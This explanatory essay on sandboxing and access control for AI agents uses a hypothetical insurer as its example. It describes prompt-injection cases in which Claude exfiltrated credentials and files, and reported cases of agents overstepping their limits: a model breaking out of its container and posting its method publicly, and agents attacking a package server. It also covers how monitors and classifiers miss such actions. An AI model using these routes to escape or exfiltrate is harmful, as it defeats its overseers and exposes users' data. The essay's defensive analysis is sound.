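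The prompt was run only 25 times, so its true success rate could be as low as about 80%. The runs also don't measure how many employees would fall for the email. Still, the rate is far higher than the roughly 0.1% for single attempts in the Gray Swan test. Differences in the model and the tasks may explain part of the gap, but the main reason is probably that the instructions seemed to come from the user. Models are supposed to follow the user's instructions, while they learn to distrust those in a document.

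The attack used two deputies, the employee and Claude. The attacker had no access to the credentials, so they got the employee to use their own access, and the employee passed the job to Claude. Anthropic thinks a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. It didn't test this, but it's plausible for someone who follows set-up instructions without knowing what each one does.

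The request seemed to come from the right person, so the model or a filter had little reason to treat it as suspicious. A network rule that blocked the outside address would have worked without anyone needing to know who wrote the prompt, and so would keeping the credentials where Claude couldn't read them.

(Somebody shared the working prompt in the company's internal chat, and a colleague then pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read that chat. The team added a marker to the discussion so it would notice if an agent picked the prompt up.)

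### Files sent to an approved address

The other case involved Cowork, whose virtual machine could connect only to approved addresses. These included Anthropic's service, which Cowork has to contact to use the model. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account.

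The proxy let the traffic through because its destination was on the list of allowed addresses, and the virtual machine kept Claude inside as intended. But Anthropic's service also stores files for anyone with an account.

Anthropic had thought of its allowlist as a list of places Claude could talk to. It now describes each entry as granting every function Claude can reach at that address. The insurer allows its agent to contact the package server to download packages. If the server also lets the agent upload a package, write a comment or start an automatic job, the insurer has allowed those too, even if no one considered them. OpenAI's agents used this kind of extra function when they turned a package server into a message board.

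Ding's uploads partly resembled this case. He sent Google's files to his own account on Google Cloud, a service his employer could hardly have blocked outright. The address alone doesn't show whether an account belongs to the company or to an employee.

Anthropic's fix makes the same distinction. A new proxy inside the virtual machine accepts a request to Anthropic's service only if it carries the token Anthropic issued to that machine, so the attacker's key no longer works. The proxy runs there because Anthropic's servers can't tell Cowork's requests apart from any other customer's, but an agent that took full control of the machine could presumably interfere with it.

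Anthropic also concluded that companies should be wary of security software they write themselves, because its hypervisors and other standard isolation tools held while the proxy it had built failed. This advice is sensible, since the standard tools have faced many more attackers. Three flaws reported in Claude Code between mid-2025 and January 2026 also support it. In each, Anthropic's own start-up code handled input from a folder before the user had said whether to trust the folder.

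The Cowork case is weaker support than it looks, because the proxy correctly enforced a rule that was too broad. A well-tested commercial proxy with the same list of allowed addresses would have let the same files out. Wide use isn't enough to make a component safe either, since the package server that OpenAI's agents broke into was a commercial product.

### How far an agent resembles an insider

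Eykholt and colleagues call an agent that runs code in response to outside input a "controllable insider threat". The comparison is useful because organisations have long experience with people they only partly trust. But several of the usual protections depend on a person's character or future prospects, and these work poorly on AI agents.

Deterrence works only on someone who has something to lose, and even then it can fail. The risk of up to ten years in prison for each trade-secret count didn't stop Ding. The insurer can't threaten its agent with prison or the end of a career. A criminal who hijacks the agent can still be prosecuted, but the insurer first has to find out who filed the form.

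Vetting didn't stop Snowden or Teixeira, who both had clearances. The closest equivalent for an agent is testing, which is much better in one respect, because a developer can put the same model through thousands of tempting situations before anyone uses it. Nobody can do that with a job applicant. However, Anthropic's Siren tests showed how often models suspect that a situation is a test. A clean record is also weak evidence of how an agent will behave if somebody hijacks it, because it can start working for an attacker as soon as it reads a paragraph containing the attacker's instructions. A loyal employee doesn't usually change sides that quickly, although the employee in Anthropic's exercise helped the attacker while remaining loyal.

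Least privilege, the rule that everyone should have only the permissions their job requires, also works well for agents and may even be easier to apply to them than to people. A claims handler who covers for sick colleagues needs broad access all year, whereas the insurer can give an agent access to one batch of claims and withdraw it an hour later. Cowork does something like this with its login. It keeps the user's own credentials outside the virtual machine and gives the agent a token that has fewer permissions, lasts for one session and can be cancelled separately.

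Separation of duties, the rule that no one person can complete a dangerous action alone, also applies to agents, but it works less well when the checkers share weaknesses. The NSA followed this rule when it made its administrators work in pairs. Suppose the agent approves 5% of malicious requests, and a second checker that fails independently also approves 5%. Only 0.25% then get past both. If the second checker is another copy of the same model reading the same text, whatever fooled the first will often fool the second, and the rate may stay near 5%. The insurer would do better with a different kind of checker, such as a simple program that refuses any payment above a fixed amount.

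A human is a different kind of checker, but gets tired. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of its permission requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up. This suggests that the insurer should save human approval for a few serious actions, although the 93% alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests were probably harmless.

An agent is also easier to test, reset and monitor than a human insider. The insurer can run an exact copy of it on the same claim form 25 times and count how often the form hijacks it. The insurer can also erase everything after each run, so that a hijack doesn't carry over to the next one, as long as nothing survives in a shared folder or the agent's stored memory. In the second product that Eykholt and colleagues tested, files survived from one session to another. Finally, the insurer can record every command the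 agent runs, while the NSA could only estimate what Snowden took.

These advantages have limits. A form that hijacks one copy of the agent will probably hijack all of them, and an agent can go through in minutes what took Ding a year. A complete log helps the insurer find out what happened, but Anthropic warns that after a hijack it may show only a successful, authorised request. The insurer would notice the hijack only if it knew the request was wrong.

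Companies also have to decide whose permissions an agent should use. If it inherits those of the user, it can do anything the user can, which is what made the pasted prompt so effective. If it has its own account, an employee in the marketing department who may not read claims can ask it to summarise one, and it becomes Hardy's compiler again. Anthropic expects some blend of the two. One version would allow an action only if both the agent and the person who asked for it have permission. With A for the actions open to the agent and R for those open to the requester, the permitted set is

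A ∩ R.

This stops the marketing employee, and it would have protected Hardy's billing file. It doesn't help when the requester's account is legitimate but someone else made the request, as in Anthropic's exercise. It is also hard to apply to a claim form. If the insurer counts the form's author as a requester, R contains almost nothing, because a member of the public has no right to read other people's claims, and the agent can't compare the form with any other claim. If the insurer doesn't count the author, the form can steer an agent that has access to every claim.

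## Designs that limit the loss when a boundary fails

The insurer can't be certain that no claim form will ever steer its agent, but it can limit in advance what the agent could reach if one did. In a test of Claude Mythos Preview, a simulated user asked the model to break out of its container and send a message. The model got out, reached the open internet and emailed the researcher. It also posted details of its method on several obscure public websites, which nobody had asked it to do. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, reports that the sandbox ran on a different computer from the system that held the model's weights (CoSAI, 2026). The model reached neither the weights nor any internal service, so the damage was small even though the container failed.

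### Leaving things out

The strongest form of isolation is to keep sensitive data out of the sandbox entirely. Anthropic observes that a credential that was never in a sandbox can't leak from it, whether the threat is a careless user, an attacker or a model that finds its own way around a restriction. This holds even if all of the sandbox's boundaries fail.

These designs also make an AI system less useful. When Claude runs code for users of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, it works in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers and can't see the files on the user's computer. Anthropic considers the damage a failure could cause minimal, but accepts that this setup also limits what Claude can do.

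The insurer could replace every name and account number with a code, using the same code whenever the same value appears. The agent could still match claims that share a bank account. But it couldn't tell that "Jon Smith" and "John Smith" are probably the same person, because similar names get unrelated codes.

Giving each agent only a tenth of the claims has a similar drawback. If the insurer splits the claims at random, a claim and its duplicate end up in the same batch only one time in ten, so the agents miss about 90% of the duplicates. Sorting the claims by treatment date before splitting them keeps most pairs together, unless someone typed the wrong date.

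The insurer could even give the agent no real claims. The agent would write its program using a few hundred invented claims, and the insurer would run the finished program on the real ones in a sandbox with no network access. A hijacked agent would then have no real claims to steal. But the invented claims would contain only the kinds of duplicate that the insurer already knows about, so the program would probably miss stranger ones.

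Keeping a credential out of the sandbox also doesn't prevent its misuse. If a proxy adds the real password to the agent's requests, a hijacked agent can't copy the password but can still make requests that use it. CoSAI describes a related case in Australia, where an assistant running on Claude was booking a gym class. The gym's system didn't check whose reservation a request concerned, and the assistant cancelled a stranger's without escaping any containment. CoSAI therefore recommends that each permission specify whose data the agent may act on and up to what limit, as well as which service it may call.

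### Three properties that are dangerous together

The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally all at once. An attacker who uses prompt injection needs all three, because the untrusted content carries the instructions to the agent and the external channel lets the agent send the data out. An agent that must hold private data is therefore less dangerous if it lacks either of the other two.

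Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. As quoted in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), the rule is that an agent should have at most two of three properties in any one session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. Including state changes makes the rule broader than Willison's version, since a hijacked agent can delete files or make a payment without sending any data out. According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, an agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

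Meta's example is Email-Bot, an assistant that reads new messages from anyone, looks through the user's old mail and sends replies. It has all three properties, so a stranger could email it an instruction to forward the user's bank statements. Email-Bot could read mail only from known contacts, which would keep out strangers but not a criminal who has taken over a contact's account. Hiding the old mail would protect the statements, but the replies would lack context. Or Email-Bot could write drafts for the user to send. This option is probably the most useful, but it relies on the user checking each draft and its recipient.

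Conffab reproduces a diagram that labels any two of the properties "Safe", which is too generous. The rule is meant to prevent the worst results of prompt injection, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without any prompt injection. The rule also covers only one session at a time, and Anthropic warns that an injection stored in an agent's long-term memory comes back every time the agent starts. Email-Bot could read a stranger's message on Monday with no access to old mail, save a note, and act on the note on Tuesday with full access. Its owner would have to treat the note as untrusted input too.

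### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Some agents are useful only with all three properties. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper whose designs reduce the risk by preventing agents from solving arbitrary tasks. CaMeL, a similar design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, fixes the agent's actions before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written.

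Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder to it.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the email without showing it to the planning model.
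3. A separate, quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. It has no tools, so hidden instructions can't make it send anything.
4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email, which makes it untrusted.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy. If the user already trusts the address, the message goes out. Otherwise the user has to approve it.

Hidden text in the email can't add a step, because the plan was complete before any model read the email. But it can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison proposed the two-model arrangement in 2023 without a defence against this. CaMeL adds one by recording where each value came from.

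*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on groups of agents that give each other tasks. Across five models, each subjected to 949 attacks, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. The rate without CaMeL varied widely by model, and was 36.1% for GPT-4.1 and zero for GPT-5.5. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the share completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, so this loss may shrink as models improve.

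In every attack that still succeeded, one agent put outside text into the instructions it wrote for a second agent, which then treated the text as coming from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed this route by sending outside text through a separate channel that the second agent's planning model can't read. None of the 949 attempts per model then succeeded, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. The team ran CaMeL without policies, so these results don't measure its protection against a substituted address.

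CaMeL also stopped most attacks in other tests, but the tests differ on whether this protection justifies the loss in speed and completed tasks. In *AutoDojo* (2026), only a few per cent of attacks succeeded against CaMeL and a similar defence. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that newly written attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, but the agent with CaMeL completed only 27.5% of its tasks. PromptArmor, a filter that screens text before the agent reads it, let through 7.5% of attacks, and the agent completed 90% of its tasks. These percentages would fit a set of 40 cases, in which CaMeL failed once and the filter three times. If so, the test shows a clear difference in usefulness but hardly any in security. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than filters, because the planning model has to write a whole program.

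A filter may be the better choice for an agent that can do little harm. CaMeL has an advantage for an agent that makes payments, because an attacker can't add a new action to the plan by rewording a message until it gets past a filter.

CaMeL's developers write that prompt injection is "not fully solved". Outside text can still put a false claim into a summary or determine which of two planned branches the program takes. People also have to write and update the policies. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that the right policy may be unknown until the user states the task. For example, an agent that has to comment on one software issue needs permission to write only to that issue, but the user's next request may need different permissions.

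They also note that CaMeL and FIDES, a related Microsoft design, both assume tools with a clear meaning, such as "send email". The insurer's agent writes software and mostly uses one tool, which runs any command it is given, so its plans would give a policy very little to check. CaMeL would be much better suited to an agent that answers customers' letters.

### Labelling data

FIDES attaches labels to data and checks them before each action. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use one label for who may read a piece of data and another for whether its source is trusted. If Ana, Ben and Cleo may read one file, and Ben, Cleo and Dev may read another, then only Ben and Cleo may read a summary of both. With S₁ and S₂ for the two sets of permitted readers and R for the recipients of the summary, the agent may send it only if

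R ⊆ S₁ ∩ S₂.

If any source is untrusted, the whole summary is labeled untrusted. A second policy lets the agent take a consequential action only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision.

With labels alone, an agent that opened one email from a stranger could do almost nothing afterwards. FIDES avoids this by putting untrusted text in a variable and showing the planning model only the variable's name. Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar. A quarantined model reads the emails and may answer only yes or no. The planning model sees this one-bit answer, which has no room for instructions. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model puts the meeting's details in another variable, and the planning model passes that variable to the calendar without reading it. An attacker can still get a false meeting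 added to the calendar, but can't make the agent send a payment instead.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o. They left out the restriction to yes-or-no answers, which most of the tasks didn't need. In their tests, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policies off, and none against FIDES with its policies on. The table gives the share of tasks each design completed when nobody was attacking.

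| Kind of task | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Workplace chat | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Averaged over the four kinds of task, FIDES reduced completion from 84% to 50%, while adding the same policies to an ordinary agent reduced it to 42%. A better model helped, as it had with CaMeL. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

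Many of the banking failures were intentional. In a typical task, the agent had to read a file and follow its instructions, which is also what an attacker wants it to do. Labels can't be used to allow this for real bills but block it for forged ones unless somebody knows which files to trust.

The result of zero successful attacks is less impressive than it looks, because Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that the test's attacks used. A company would have to guess which fields an attacker might use. FIDES also doesn't aim for noninterference, which Costa and colleagues considered too restrictive, so an outsider who sees that the agent created a calendar entry can infer that an email asked for a meeting. FIDES doesn't cover leaks through timing either.

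### The price of separate components

AI assistants often keep the instructions for every app they use in one shared memory, where a ride-booking app could include an instruction to inflate a rival's fares. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) instead gives each app its own copy of the model and its own memory. Messages between apps go through a central hub and need the user's permission.

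In tests, IsolateGPT did everything that an unprotected version could do. It added less than 30% to the response time for 75.73% of queries, so an answer that used to take ten seconds would usually take less than thirteen. This delay is a much smaller drawback than losing a third of the tasks, but the protection is also narrower. IsolateGPT limits what one app can do to another, and it still depends on the user's judgement when the hub asks for permission.

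### Layers that fail together

The insurer will probably combine several of these measures. Suppose it puts the agent behind a virtual machine, a network rule and a filter that checks commands, and that each fails in one run out of 100. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same run is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. But suppose one administrator password controls all three, and the agent finds it in one run out of 1,000. The chance of complete failure is then about

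0.001 + 0.000001 ≈ 0.001,

a thousand times higher. Making each layer ten times stronger would barely change this result, and neither would a fourth layer with the same password. Giving each layer its own password would.

According to CoSAI, a fixed database password and a reusable key to Hugging Face's private network worsened the damage from a security incident at the company. CoSAI recommends issuing a new credential for each task and cancelling it when the task ends.

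Layers that share a kernel can also fail together. Anthropic lists six main isolation mechanisms for Cowork's virtual machine, but only two operate outside the guest kernel, so an agent that takes over that kernel defeats the other four at once. If six layers each failed independently one time in 100, all six would fail together once in a trillion. If an agent also took over the kernel one time in 100, and the outer two layers still failed independently at the same rate, all six would fail together about once in a million. Anthropic designed the virtual machine with this in mind and relies mainly on the outer two. In the four popular agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, the part that controls access to files has the same privileges as the part that processes input, so an attacker who takes over one may get both.

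Multiplying the probabilities is also valid only if the agent has to get through every layer in a single try. An agent that has got past one layer can usually stay there and start on the next. With a 1% chance per try and 100 tries at each layer, it has a 63% chance of getting through each one and about a 25% chance of getting through all three. It needs 300 tries on average, rather than the million that multiplication would give. If the insurer starts every run in a fresh environment, the agent loses its progress when the run ends.

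The failure rates are mostly guesses. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* cites a test of 1,709 real denylists (lists of commands an agent may not run). Between 69.0% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. The survey also found that researchers almost never test isolation and access control on a shared benchmark, so there is little evidence about how often the two fail together.

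### Acting before the wall gives way

If layers mainly buy time, they protect the insurer only when somebody uses that time. Let W be how long the wall holds, D how long it takes to notice the attack, and R how long it then takes to stop it. The wall is good enough if

D + R < W.

A boundary that takes an agent ten hours to breach is enough if an alarm sounds within an hour and staff stop the agent two hours later. If the alarm sounds at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody looks at it until 9 a.m. on Monday, the agent has had 63 more hours to get through. Even a much stronger boundary may not be enough if staff see the alarm and decide to let the run continue, as OpenAI staff did in June 2026.

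"Ten hours" may also be only an average. If the agent is equally likely to break through at any moment, and takes ten hours on average, the chance that it gets out before anyone stops it is

1 − e^(−(D + R)/10),

with the times in hours. That is 26% for a three-hour response and 5% for a half-hour one.

People ignore alarms partly because most are false. Suppose one run in 1,000 contains a real attempt to get out, and the alarm sounds in 90% of those runs and 1% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 runs it sounds 1,089 times, and only 90 of those alarms, about 8%, are real. Anyone who has to investigate them all will soon expect the next one to be false. The insurer would do better to have software end the run whenever the alarm sounds, though this would also end about 1% of its harmless runs.

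Alerts about blocked attempts are especially useful because they come while the boundary is still working. CoSAI warns that an owner learns nothing from a boundary that blocks silently. It recommends alerts for refused connections and for attempts to change the sandbox's settings, and storing the records where the agent can't edit them. It also recommends testing before each run that the sandbox enforces its rules.

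Isolation can make detection slower. Companies' monitoring software can't inspect activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, so administrators depend on logs they collect afterwards. If they collect the logs once a day, an attack goes unnoticed for 12 hours on average, which is longer than the ten-hour wall would hold.

How much a quick response helps also depends on what has leaked, because the insurer can cancel a stolen password within minutes but can't cancel a medical history. A password that expires after an hour limits the damage even if nobody is awake to respond.

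### The pressure to open the boundary

Boundaries also weaken because they get in people's way. Claude Code users approved about 93% of its permission prompts, and they showed signs of fatigue within weeks of its launch. Anthropic then added a sandbox in which the agent can work largely without asking, which cut prompts by 84%. A tighter boundary can therefore make supervision easier by leaving fewer prompts to review, although people may not read those more carefully.

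Anthropic has since handed many approvals to a classifier, a model that judges whether each command is safe. This "auto mode" wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands, but it misses about 17% of the actions in which the agent oversteps its task. If an agent overstepped five times and the misses were independent, there would be a 61% chance that at least one of those actions got through. Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one. Willison reports in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* that auto mode became the default in 2026 for subscribers on three of Anthropic's plans.

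Reliability problems can also push designers to weaken a boundary. The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, where no component had the authority to grant an exception. But when the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork didn't work at all. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop out of the machine, so that only the code the agent executes stayed inside. It also moved out some of the programs that connect Cowork to other software, partly because they were hard to audit inside the machine. Anthropic judges that moving the loop had little effect on security, and that may well be right. Still, a series of such changes, each made for a sensible reason, can weaken a boundary considerably.

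Users without a good sandbox have to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to their files and answering constant requests for approval. The survey of execution security describes a review of 290 reports of misuse across 13 agent systems, which found that people often faced this choice. Someone with a deadline will probably choose unrestricted access.

### Matching three kinds of data to a boundary

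The table covers the source code of a tool that the insurer publishes, the insurer's customer records, and the weights of the model its agent uses, which belong to an AI developer. The money figures are invented, except for the cost of attacking the weights, which is based on RAND's upper categories of attacker.

| | Public code | Customer records | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Nothing if someone copies it, $50,000 if an agent plants a flaw | $5 million | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
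| Likely actor | The agent itself, or someone who hides instructions in the code | A criminal who files a claim form, or the agent itself | A state or a major criminal group, perhaps with an insider |
| Cost of an attack | A few dollars | $5,000 | $1 million or more |
| Time to detect | A day, when a colleague reviews the change | Too long, since one record can leave in under a second | Hours, if someone watches the traffic |
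| Boundary | An up-to-date container with no passwords and a short allowlist | A fresh micro-VM for each run, with no network | A separate network with a limit on outgoing data |

To choose between the container and the micro-VM, the insurer can compare what the stronger boundary costs with what it saves. Suppose the container fails in a harmful way with a probability of 5% a year, that the micro-VM without a network reduces this to 0.5%, and that the change costs $40,000 a year. For the customer records, the expected loss falls from $250,000 to $25,000, so the insurer should pay. For the public code it falls from $2,500 to $250, so it shouldn't. The change is worthwhile if a failure would cost more than

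$40,000 / 0.045 ≈ $890,000.

This calculation leaves out the harm an escaped agent could do to other companies, which doesn't depend on the value of the insurer's code. So the container needs a short allowlist and no passwords, even though the code is public. If the insurer has already paid for micro-VMs to protect the claims, it might as well use them for the code too.

For the customer records, preventing a leak matters more than responding to one quickly. A 10-kilobyte record takes less than a tenth of a second to send at 1 million bits per second, and the insurer can't get it back once it is out. The insurer should therefore copy the packages in beforehand, leave out every field the agent doesn't need, and give the agent's output only to staff who are already allowed to see the claims. An automatic stop is still useful because it can limit a leak to one record instead of a million.

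At the same speed, a thief would need about three months to copy out a terabyte of weights. If the developer checked the traffic every week, the thief could take at most about 8% of the weights before the developer noticed, and an incomplete copy is probably of little use.

But the model's answers to customers also have to leave. If each user receives about 1,600 bits of text per second, a link of 1 million bits per second can serve about 600 people at once. To serve 60,000, the developer needs 100 such links. A thief who controlled all of them could send a different part of the weights through each and finish in less than a day. The weekly check would then come too late, so the developer needs an alarm on the total traffic and someone with the authority to cut the links within hours, including at night. An insider could also carry the weights out on a disk, which no network limit would prevent.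 This is one reason RAND's highest security level includes special hardware.
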